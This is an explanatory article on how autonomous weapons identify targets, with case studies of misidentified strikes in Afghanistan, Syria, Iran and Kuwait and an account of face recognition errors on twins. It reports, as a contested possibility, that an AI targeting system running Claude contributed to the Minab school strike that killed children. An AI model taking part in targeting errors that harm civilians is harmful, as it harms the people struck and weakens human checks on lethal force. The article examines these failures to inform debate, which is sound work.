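# Autonomous weapons and uncertain target identity: when a machine may be wrong about whom it is about to kill

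## What does it mean for a weapon to identify its target?

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. To do this, it must identify targets, which means using its sensors to determine whether a person or object is a target. It can make a mistake because someone or something resembles the target by accident, because the records used to search for the target contain errors, or because an enemy has arranged the resemblance. Soldiers make the same mistakes, but when an autonomous weapon makes one, no person checks the identification before it fires.

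Suppose a commander sends such a drone to kill one man, a bomb-maker whose name and photographs an intelligence service has on file. The drone circles over a courtyard, and a man whose face matches the photographs walks out of a door. He may be the bomb-maker, the bomb-maker's brother, a stranger who looks like him, or a man whose photographs a clerk put in the bomb-maker's file by mistake. The camera image would be much the same in every case.

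### Type, status and individual

Identifying a target can mean determining its type (a lorry or a missile launcher, a man with a rifle or a man with a rake), its status (combatant, civilian or friend), or which individual it is. People treat these as one question because a soldier often answers all three at a glance.

An attacker can get one of these right and another wrong. It may be right that the man with the rifle is armed but miss that he is a policeman or a farmer guarding his goats, or be right that the man in the courtyard is the bomb-maker but miss that he has his hands up. Type is the easiest of the three for a sensor to identify, because it depends mostly on shape, heat and movement. Status is a legal and social fact, visible only when people display it with a uniform, a red cross or a white flag.

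In a war between states, most targeting is status-based. The law of war allows an attacker to kill an enemy soldier because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, with exceptions for medics, chaplains, the wounded and those who surrender. A drone that confuses one infantryman with another from the same platoon has made no legally significant error. Individual identity matters in targeted killing, where the case for the attack is based on a file about one person. It also matters against fighters who wear no uniform, because the attacker has to infer their status from what they are doing at the time or from who they are. The second method, identity-based targeting, makes mistakes about the individual much more serious, because an attacker who mistakes a fighter's brother for the fighter is probably attacking a civilian.

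*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides the legal duty to verify a target into gathering information, judging its reliability, characterising the target legally, and individuation. Individuation, the step at issue here, means confirming that the person or object in view is the one to which the intelligence and the legal assessment refer. Analysts and lawyers can do much of the other work weeks ahead, but individuation has to wait until a possible target comes into view, and an autonomous weapon must then do it without them.

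### From target profile to attack

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the words used above, and adds that a system still counts if an operator can watch it and override it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and note its breadth. It does not require artificial intelligence, and it covers missile interceptors, landmines, and anti-radiation missiles, which home on the emissions of an enemy radar. Some governments have preferred a stricter test. Britain's Ministry of Defence used to reserve the term for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had none.

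Identification caused less argument with older systems such as Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 and more than twenty other states have adopted. Phalanx searches for, tracks and fires at incoming threats with no operator input during the engagement. Sari notes that such weapons have so far mainly faced targets that are military by nature, in places with few civilians. An anti-ship missile is a military object whoever launched it, so correctly identifying it as a missile also establishes that it is a military target. Recognising a vehicle on a road or a person in a field does not establish whether the target is military or civilian.

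Before launch, people set a target profile, the set of features that the weapon's sensors will try to match. For a landmine, the profile is a weight on a pressure plate. For a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, it can be a picture of a building. The Ukrainian specialist Beskrestnov, known as Flash, explains in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* that an operator can set the drone to fly a given way and attack the first warehouse that looks like the one in the picture. For the man in the courtyard, the profile would be a numerical description of his face, which software computes from the photographs on file.

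After launch, software searches the camera image for candidates, meaning regions that might contain a warehouse or a face. Anything it misses at this step never gets a score. It compares each candidate *x* with the profile and computes a score *s(x)*, say between 0 and 1, which rises with the resemblance. People have also chosen a threshold *t* beforehand. The weapon attacks if *s(x)* ≥ *t* and otherwise keeps searching. If *t* is 0.90, it kills a man who scores 0.91 but not one who scores 0.89, though the two scores may differ only because of the angle of the sun.

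This procedure can make two kinds of error. In a false match, the software reports that two records, here the photograph on file and the face in the courtyard, show the same person when they do not. In a missed match, it rejects the right person. A lookalike is any person or object whose observable features resemble the target's closely enough to cause a false match, whether by chance, kinship or design. Raising *t* reduces false matches but increases missed ones. No value of *t* eliminates both unless every lookalike scores below every image of the real target, which cannot be assumed when the target may have brothers, dust may obscure a face, and the photograph on file may be ten years old. The probability that the man is the bomb-maker also depends on how many similar men live nearby and whether the bomb-maker was ever in the town, so a score of 0.97 does not mean that he is 97% likely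 to be the bomb-maker.

This loop may not include any check of the target's status. Unless the profile includes a visible sign of status, such as a uniform, people have decided that question before launch by choosing what the weapon should look for and where.

This is why it is hard to say who "selects" the target. Sari observes that the word can cover both the operator's choice of a category and the machine's discovery of an instance, or only the discovery, and that there is no authoritative account of which is meant. American policy has a separate class for semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. One could argue that the courtyard drone belongs in that class because a person chose the bomb-maker, but that person chose only a name and some photographs, and the machine still selects which person to attack.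 Classifying the drone one way or the other does not change the danger to the brother.

Much of the AI in military targeting is decision-support software, which produces assessments, predictions and recommendations that a human then decides whether to act on. Legally, this software is not a weapon, but an autonomous weapon is. A headquarters can also apply far more data and computing power to a doubtful case than a small drone can carry. When decision-support software makes a false match, it appears on a screen, where a person may or may not question it, whereas the same error in an autonomous weapon results in an attack.

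### Friend or foe, positive identification and rules of engagement

Armed forces had ways of handling doubtful identifications long before this software existed. One is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio question and answer by which military platforms recognise their own side. A correct reply is good evidence of a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because an airliner does not carry the military codes and a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder. People on foot seldom carry anything that could reply, so IFF would not help in the courtyard.

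Positive identification is the military requirement to establish, to a stated degree of certainty, that a person or object is a lawful target. It usually concerns the target's status, so a soldier can positively identify a sniper without knowing who the sniper is. The attacker must also know that this is the right man only when the target's lawfulness depends on his identity, as the bomb-maker's does.

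Rules of engagement are orders from a state or commander on when and how troops may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. National policy can also be stricter than the law. No treaty forbids weapons that kill without human intervention, but Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that Ukrainian decision-makers have been discussing with defence companies whether to relax this restriction.

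### What was in use by late 2026

For most of the war in Ukraine, "AI drones" have done less than the name suggests. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described machine vision that could memorise the image of a target and stay locked on it, even if the target moved or jamming cut the operator's signal. The drones could not tell targets apart on their own, and a person still had to pick one. Software that recognises types of equipment has also improved. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts its average range in combat at about one kilometre, up from 300 metres, and its range in the best conditions at two kilometres. Three reports from 2026 describe more advanced capabilities, but the quality of their evidence varies widely.

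The earliest event took place around mid-2024 near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, and became public only in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front in what he called "Terminator Mode", with no video feed or link to an operator. Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit a truck. He said his company has not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that a later system of his, a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors, keeps a human at the last step.

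Almost all of this account comes from one manufacturer. Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and that Ukraine's official position is that it fields no such weapons. Nobody watched the attacks, because the link had been cut, and on a busy stretch of front other weapons could have killed the same men. Some later commentary is still more certain than this evidence allows. For example, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, treats the deaths of at least two combatants as settled. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the drones did little to identify their targets. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Whoever drew the boundary of the search area would have made everyone inside it a target, including any soldier trying to surrender and any civilian who had stayed behind.

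The evidence from Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, is much better. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a gas station there and killed three civilians. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. *The New York Times* reconstructed the attack in August from the findings of Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that article, the wreckage of this drone and others like it contained cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas to communicate with an operator. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. Its computer was unencrypted, so the experts could view stored images of terrain and read code that they said showed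 what kinds of target it had been trained to recognise, reportedly including propane tanks.

The missing antenna and the radio silence are strong evidence that nobody was steering at the end. The claim that the computer chose the final aim point is a reasonable inference from the code, though it comes from one side in the war. The reporters photographed Nvidia modules in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed people. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the experts believe these were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop.

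Zaporizhzhia, though, was not a case of mistaken identity. The Insider reported that operators had directed the drone to that particular gas station, and that on the last stretch it failed to get round a building and blew up short of the tanks. The recognition software may have worked perfectly, because it was built to recognise a type of target, not to take account of the people sheltering nearby. The operators, in Castellanos-Jankiewicz's words, "selected a target category, not a victim", and they had to settle before launch whether a civilian gas station was a lawful target at all.

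Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, with no deaths reported so far. Beskrestnov says that Russia has put AI on its cheapest drone along the entire front. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced it had disrupted a Russian group that was using the company's coding tool to try to develop a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones. This does not show that anyone has used such a swarm.

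The remaining report is the closest to the case of the man in the courtyard, but its evidence is the weakest. In May 2026 a pro-war Russian Telegram channel warned that Ukrainian drones had begun to guide themselves by "facial contours" and heat signatures. Litnarovych, in *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock Onto Faces*, notes that nobody has independently verified this. A video that circulated with the claim appears to show a precise strike at the level of a Russian soldier's head. Chase Tactical's *Ukraine Deploys AI Drones with Facial Recognition and Heat Signature Targeting* presents the claim much more confidently in its headline than in its text. It also reports a more mundane explanation from a Ukrainian open-source channel, which said the drone had a directional charge and fired it from about ten metres away.

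Even if the Russian channel was right, steering towards the contours of a face doesn't require identifying the person. A phone camera can focus on a face without identifying anyone. To pick out one man, a drone would have to carry a description of his face and compare it with every face it saw, and nothing in the video suggests that anyone had loaded that soldier's photograph.

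## How have armed forces come to strike the wrong target?

None of the attacks reported from Ukraine involved an autonomous weapon searching for one particular person, so the best evidence on how identifications fail comes from human decisions. Four cases between 2010 and 2026 are publicly documented in enough detail to look for the step where the error occurred. In all four, as far as anyone has reported, people chose the target and decided to fire.

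Armed forces in these cases made four kinds of error. They connected a record to the wrong person, relied on a record that had gone out of date, misread a sensor, or held on to an identification despite evidence against it. Most of the cases combine at least two of these errors.

### Takhar, 2010: one man's phone, another man's file

On 2 September 2010, US special forces attacked a car from the air in the Rustaq district of Takhar, a northern Afghan province. Their target was Muhammad Amin. ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, described him as a senior member of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, an armed Islamist group, and as the Taliban's deputy "shadow governor", the second-ranking official in their parallel administration of the province. The strike killed Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had given up fighting in 2001.

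The error began when analysts who were monitoring calls to map insurgent networks concluded that Amin was using Zabet Amanullah's phone. They took the two to be the same man, but Amanullah was a real person with his own history. From then on, they tracked Amanullah believing he was Amin.

Everything that followed seems to have worked. In ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010), published ten days after the strike, the Italian general Luigi Scollo called the information behind it "extremely accurate". The analysts had followed a sedan along remote roads, and the aircraft hit that car and none of the other five in the convoy. A strike this accurate can still hit the wrong man, because tracking a phone to a car is good evidence that the phone's user is in the car but doesn't establish who the user is.

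A team of ISAF and Afghan government officials reviewed the strike and concluded that it had killed the intended target, though they could not rule out civilian casualties. Early press reports had described the car as part of an election party. The team watched the aircraft's video and saw no campaign material on the outside of the vehicle. Scollo left open the question of why "an election official or candidate was traveling with a known terrorist". Scollo treated this as a question about the official, but the official's presence was also evidence against the identification, because there would be nothing to explain if no terrorist was in the car.

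Clark (2011), in *The Takhar attack*, reconstructed the case for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organisation. She interviewed survivors, witnesses, police, senior Afghan officials and, unusually, senior officers of the special forces unit that had carried out the attack. Her evidence also includes an interview with Amin himself, alive in Pakistan. The military still maintained that it had killed the right person. Clark's account is much stronger, because ISAF's public statement contained no evidence linking the phone to Amin, which was the only point in dispute. The man in Pakistan could in principle have lied about being Amin, but he was only one witness among many.

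Clark blames a dependence on signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications, with almost no human sources to check it against. Asking a few questions in Takhar about who Zabet Amanullah was might have exposed the mistake. The false link also endangered everyone near him. ISAF noted that other passengers were carrying weapons, and Clark asks whether US forces were treating being near a listed target as enough to turn a presumed civilian into a combatant. If they were, one wrong entry on the list could make several people in the same car look like lawful targets.

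### Syria, 2023: watching the wrong man for days

On the morning of 3 May 2023, a US drone fired a missile near Qorqanya, a town in north-western Syria, and killed Lotfi Hassan Misto, a 56-year-old former bricklayer who was out with his sheep. US forces believed they were attacking a senior al-Qaeda leader, whom they have never publicly named.

Members of the U.S. Senate (2023) described the hours after the strike in a letter to the defence secretary. Rescuers from the White Helmets, a Syrian civil defence group, arrived within ten minutes of a resident's call. At 1.09 p.m. they named the dead man on Twitter and said he was a civilian killed while grazing sheep. Nearly two hours later, at 2.56 p.m., US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced the strike and wrongly identified its target as a senior al-Qaeda leader. It had not confirmed who was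 dead, and some of the commander's subordinates had reportedly urged him to wait.

CENTCOM knew about the rescuers' message but did not consider it solid enough to justify a review. The military took two weeks to begin a preliminary assessment. A day later, *The Washington Post* published its own investigation, in which a defence official admitted that the Pentagon was no longer confident it had killed an al-Qaeda leader.

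A general with a team of ten then interviewed more than forty witnesses and finished in November 2023. Almost six months later, CENTCOM published *May 3, 2023 Investigation Findings* (2024), in which it admitted that US forces had misidentified their target and killed a civilian, whom it named. It also said that the strike had complied with the law of armed conflict and US policy, and that many of the facts were classified. Outsiders cannot check the finding of compliance because CENTCOM withheld the evidence for it.

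A defence official told The Washington Post (2024) that "confirmation bias and insufficient red teaming" were to blame. Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, and red teaming means assigning people to challenge a plan's assumptions before anyone acts on it. The official said the intended target had escaped and was still at large. Officials did not disclose how he escaped, or how the people watching Misto failed to notice that they had the wrong man.

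Misto was also falsely linked to a target, though nobody outside the military knows whether the link came from a face, a house, a phone, an informant or something else. The public record does show that further surveillance failed to correct the mistake. The official said that US forces had tracked Misto "for some time", believing him to be their man, and neighbours told the newspaper that aircraft had circled for about two weeks. In that time the watchers presumably saw what his family later described, a man who kept sheep and chickens and seldom went further than the mosque. Long surveillance can establish that the man on the hillside today is the same man as yesterday, but it provides much less evidence about whether he is the man in the file. A quiet life is some evidence that he is not, but a fugitive might live quietly as well, and analysts who are already convinced will tend to interpret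 the quiet life as a disguise.

Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale who has studied other US airstrikes, told *The Washington Post* that "the exact same mistakes happen over and over and over again."

### Minab, 2026: a school in an old file

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during morning lessons. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) counts two missiles, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* counts three. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and began calling parents to fetch them, and the second hit that room.

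The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security, a fence separating it from the base went up sometime between 2013 and 2016, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. By 2026, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, the walls were blue and pink, and the school had been online for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US armed forces with intelligence on possible targets, still labelled the building as part of the base. CENTCOM officers reportedly relied on that label for their coordinates without checking it against recent images.

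Unlike the phone in Takhar, the record did refer to the building that the missiles hit, but it had been out of date for about ten years. Individuation would only have confirmed that this was the building in the file, so it would not have prevented the strike.

Published death tolls for the Iranian school strike range from 156 to 182. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) gave at least 165 civilians. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180, and a July letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports of at least 175, including about 120 children. The highest count, 168 children and 14 adults, comes from Iranian state media, quoted in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026). The lowest, 156, is the Minab prosecutor's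 final count, relayed by Crust News: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. It is probably the best available, because it is the only one to list the dead by category and an Iranian prosecutor had no obvious reason to undercount.

In 2019 at least one American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Nobody had connected that tool to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

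CNN found a different failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development software repeatedly displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts are compatible. The analyst's note was specific but never reached the people who needed it, while the warnings reached them but concerned only the age of the data. Officials couldn't have learned from those warnings that the site was a school, but they had no excuse for assuming that nothing had changed. If CNN's sources are right, the Minab strike involved both an outdated record and resistance to contrary evidence.

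People have argued since the first week about whether AI had any part in this. The US campaign relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven merges satellite and drone imagery, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and proposes which unit should strike a target and with which weapon. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude was running inside Maven, and that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

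Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, less than three weeks after the attack, that AI was not at fault. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told him that the compound had probably been on a target list that the US had compiled over decades, whereas the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike. Albergotti argues that software would have been less likely to make this mistake, since it can compare new satellite images with old ones and search the internet. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

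Later reporting suggested otherwise. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old imagery, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI had all contributed, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Crust News relays an October report by Bloomberg that the review's report was nearly finished and that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December 2026.

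These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Neither Albergotti's sources nor Bloomberg's blame AI for the original label, which was older than the software. It remains unclear whether officers relied on Maven's output instead of making a check that somebody should have made. According to Just Security, if the system took in the DIA's old codes with no step to verify them, it may have "laundered" the error into the strike plan by making it look like fresh analysis. Bloomberg's sources deserve somewhat more weight than Albergotti's because they spoke after investigators had done their work. But both groups are anonymous, and no public document shows what Maven displayed about the school or who looked at it.

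A UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, which the US State Department rejects.

### Kuwait, 2026: three friendly jets

Two days later, the mistake was about the target's status. At about 7 a.m. on 2 March, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, an American ally, and all six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) stated that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* soon reported that people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter and no longer thought a ground-based missile battery was the most likely cause.

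A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that a pilot who meets an unknown aircraft should first send the IFF question, then fly close enough to look if no friendly code comes back. Even an aircraft that the pilot can't identify is not a target unless it shows hostile intent, and "if they're just flying, that's not hostile intent." Because all six crew survived, the former pilot inferred that the missiles were small heat-seekers fired from behind. Such missiles usually have a short range, so the attacker may have been close enough to see the American jets, which don't look much like any Iranian aircraft.

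Nobody has established which of these steps failed. The F-15s' transponders may have been off or faulty, the Kuwaiti pilot may never have queried them, or a controller may have told him that the aircraft were hostile. A misread sensor is the most likely explanation, but it is unconfirmed. The expectation of an attack probably contributed too. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before, and Kuwait's defence ministry said that its forces had confronted hostile aircraft around dawn. Iranian pilots have claimed that they caused the confusion. If a single Kuwaiti fighter did shoot down all three jets, its pilot made the same misjudgement three times in a row, and nothing he saw between shots corrected it.

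In September the US Congressional Research Service listed the three aircraft as losses to friendly fire, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). The listing confirms the type of loss but not its cause, and neither government appears to have published a final investigation.

American forces also attack one another, so poor coordination between allies cannot fully explain such errors. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter that was preparing to land on its own carrier. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that an F-16 pilot ejected near the strait on 4 December 2026 because of what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It is not yet clear whether anything hit the F-16.

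### What an autonomous weapon would inherit, avoid or repeat

These cases do not measure how often an autonomous weapon would be wrong, because a Tomahawk flies to coordinates that people have given it and a person commanded each of the other attacks. They also do not measure how often people are wrong, because they are known for having gone badly. They do allow a thought experiment in which everything stays the same until the last step, when a machine replaces the person who fires.

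An autonomous weapon could have made the same mistake in Takhar. If its target profile had been the signal of Amanullah's phone, a weapon with a flawless sensor would have found the phone, matched it, killed its owner and logged a correct match. The analysts made the false link before the profile existed, so better recognition would only have made the weapon act on their mistake more reliably. The same may be true of Misto, depending on what connected him with the al-Qaeda leader. If it was a physical resemblance, a careful comparison of faces might have ruled him out, but if it was a house or an informant, the weapon's target profile would have described Misto himself.

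An autonomous weapon would also act on an outdated record unless its designers had made it check the record against its sensor data. A weapon that flies to a stored position would have hit the school just as the Tomahawks did. One that compares its camera image with an old photograph of the base might have failed to recognise the repainted building and flown on. That would have saved the children by accident, but an engineer who wanted fewer missed matches might have set the matching threshold low enough for the weapon to attack. Deliberate protection would require a different test that looks for signs of a school, such as a playground or children, and stops the attack when it finds them.

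Machines are most likely to outperform people on the sensor errors. Software can send an IFF query every time, and it would not be nervous after the deaths of six soldiers the day before. It could also compare an aircraft's shape with a library of friendly types before each shot, including the second and third. These checks would have helped in Kuwait only if the pilot was at fault. If the F-15s' transponders did not reply, a machine would have received no reply either, and its designers would have had to decide in advance how it should respond. They would also have had to program in the former pilot's rule about hostile intent, which is harder to specify than a jet's shape.

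It is less clear whether an autonomous weapon would resist contrary evidence as people do. People may resist it to protect their reputations or because they have already announced a success on Twitter, and a program has neither motive. But a program that only searches, scores what it finds and compares the score with a threshold cannot take contrary evidence into account unless people have designed it to. Two weeks of sheep-keeping could have changed the minds of the analysts watching Misto, although it did not, whereas a weapon matching his face to a fixed profile would have given it no weight because the profile would not cover such behaviour.

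To catch errors like the one at Minab, some targeting specialists want software to compare target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person, The Decoder reports. Engineers could go further and build a weapon that will not attack unless someone has recently verified its target data. But if CNN's sources are right, the targeting software already produced warnings and officials in a hurry passed over them, and the same officials could order someone to switch off that safeguard.

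Speed makes any inherited error worse. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). If, purely for illustration, one entry in 200 had been as out of date as Minab's, five targets would have been wrong on the first day and 65 by the end of the month. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Autonomous weapons could strike even faster, because no person would have to approve each attack. Their errors would also be less independent. A thousand drones carrying the same bad profile would all make the same mistake, whereas two analysts may make different mistakes about the same man.

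A repeated error does more damage the longer it goes uncorrected, and armed forces have been slow to correct theirs. CENTCOM took a year to admit in public that it had killed Misto. In the Takhar case, the military was still defending its identification eight months later. After Minab, CNN reports, CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from the people involved, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid the same mistake. By early July, no one had ordered the DIA's usual in-depth review. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

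CENTCOM re-examined the strike only after Misto's neighbours, the White Helmets and a newspaper had all contradicted it. It at least had people who had watched the strike and could be questioned. The Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut, however, sent back no video. When a drone like that attacks by exploding, it may destroy the only images of whoever it identified as its target.

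## How well can a machine tell a person from a lookalike?

Software can now make the kind of careful face comparison that might have saved Lotfi Misto, at least when the photographs are clear and frontal. It is much less accurate with close relatives and with small, blurred faces seen from far away or from above, and both problems may occur at once when a weapon is searching for one man.

### From a face to a score

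*Face Recognition* (Grother 2026), a talk by a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how a system compares faces. A detector finds the face in the image, and software aligns it so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, then turns the face into a list of numbers called a template. Another program compares this template with a stored one and computes the similarity score that the system checks against its threshold.

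A common way to compare two templates *a* and *b* is to take the cosine of the angle between them, *s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). A real template may contain several hundred numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the bomb-maker's stored template is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a man in the courtyard has the template (0.8, 0.6, 0). Both vectors have length 1, so the score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A second man with the template (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48. With a threshold of 0.90, the software accepts the first man as a match and rejects the second.

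Developers train the network by showing it pairs of photographs and adjusting its parameters to raise the score when both show the same person and lower it when they don't, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The numbers in a template don't stand for anything as simple as the width of a nose, but with enough training the network produces similar templates for the same face in different light and at different ages. Grother describes two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but two from 2024 and 2025 gave them scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach.

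Grother, Ngan and Watson note in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a NIST tutorial, that developers use different ranges for their scores. Engineers therefore have to find the right threshold by experiment. They run the software on a huge number of pairs of different people and look for the score that only one pair in, say, a million reaches. The false match rate they obtain holds for photographs and people like those in the experiment.

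### One claimed identity or many

A passport gate makes a one-to-one comparison, checking whether the traveller is the person in the passport. A one-to-many search compares an unknown face with every face in a database, so each entry adds another chance of error. If the false match rate for a single comparison is *f* and the errors are independent, a stranger will match at least one of *N* entries with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or roughly *N* × *f* when that product is small. At a false match rate of one in a million, a stranger has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching someone on a list of 1,000 wanted men.

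The courtyard drone compares everyone who walks past with the one face it has on file. Each comparison is like the one at the passport gate, except that nobody in the courtyard has claimed to be the bomb-maker. If ten thousand people walk past, the drone has as many chances of error as it would in a search through ten thousand photographs.

Large searches also tend to find lookalikes. NIST's tutorial describes a test in which researchers added a picture of their colleague Mei Ngan to a database of 12 million mugshots, then searched it with a photograph of her sister. Ten algorithms ranked Ngan first. In another search, five algorithms ranked Nijeer Parks first when given a photograph of the real suspect in a crime for which New Jersey police had wrongly arrested Parks. The scores were low in both cases, so a strict threshold might have rejected these matches.

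Police investigators often set the threshold at zero, look at the best few candidates and judge for themselves. Grother contrasts this with "lights out" identification, in which the system treats any score above the threshold as the answer. An autonomous weapon has to work that way, so its threshold matters much more.

A stricter threshold also rejects more images of the right person, so the best setting depends on the use. When the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of the US Congress with mugshots, the software falsely matched 28 members. Amazon objected that the testers had left the threshold at its default of 80%, whereas the company recommended 99% for police work. Neither side disputed that the number of false matches depended heavily on a setting that a customer could easily overlook.

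### Results on good photographs

NIST tests face recognition algorithms from around the world on photographs that their developers have never seen. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best system as of 30 March 2026 missed about one in 500 true matches between mugshots, at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million. Lower-ranked software also does well. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes a newcomer that ranked 112th of more than 350 on photographs from border crossings and missed about 1% of true matches at the same false match rate.

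Searches of large databases are nearly as accurate. By early 2025, the best system searching 1.6 million mugshots missed a person who was among them about once in 2,000 searches. It gave a false match in about one in 300 searches for people who were not in the database.

Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a talk from the software company ROC, found that the top ten algorithms' accuracy on mugshots had hardly changed in three years. This may be because so few errors are left. Over the same period, errors in matching visa photographs with border photographs fell by about a third. A rival, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), announced in August that its errors on that kind of search were more than 40% lower than those of its 2025 entry. Both companies sell the software, but NIST produced the underlying results.

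Even a moderate drop in image quality has a large effect. When the best mugshot system compares kiosk pictures with a database of visa photographs, it misses about one match in 30, although a person at a kiosk stands close to the camera in decent light.

### Twins and brothers

Most people in a mugshot database are unrelated, so a low average error rate is weak evidence that an algorithm can tell relatives apart. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested algorithms on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. Most of the pairs had posed for high-quality portraits at an annual twins festival in Ohio between 2010 and 2018, and the others came from travel and immigration records. The researchers set each algorithm's threshold so that it would mistakenly match one in 10,000 pairs of unrelated people of the same sex.

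At that setting, five of the most accurate algorithms falsely matched identical twins in 99.5% to 99.6% of comparisons. The rate was 78% to 85% for same-sex fraternal twins and 3% to 16% for a brother and sister. Algorithms that were more accurate on mugshots were not more accurate on twins. A few seemed able to tell identical twins apart, but they also failed to match photographs of the same twin. Hanaoka and colleagues concluded that a threshold high enough to exclude twins would reject so many true matches that the software would be useless.

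Four years later, Grother's 2026 talk still shows identical twins and same-sex fraternal twins scoring above the one-in-10,000 threshold. The FBI has collected data at the same festival for more than 15 years and uses twins to stress-test face, fingerprint and iris recognition, according to Identity Week's *FBI evaluates next gen AI biometrics through long term twins research*.

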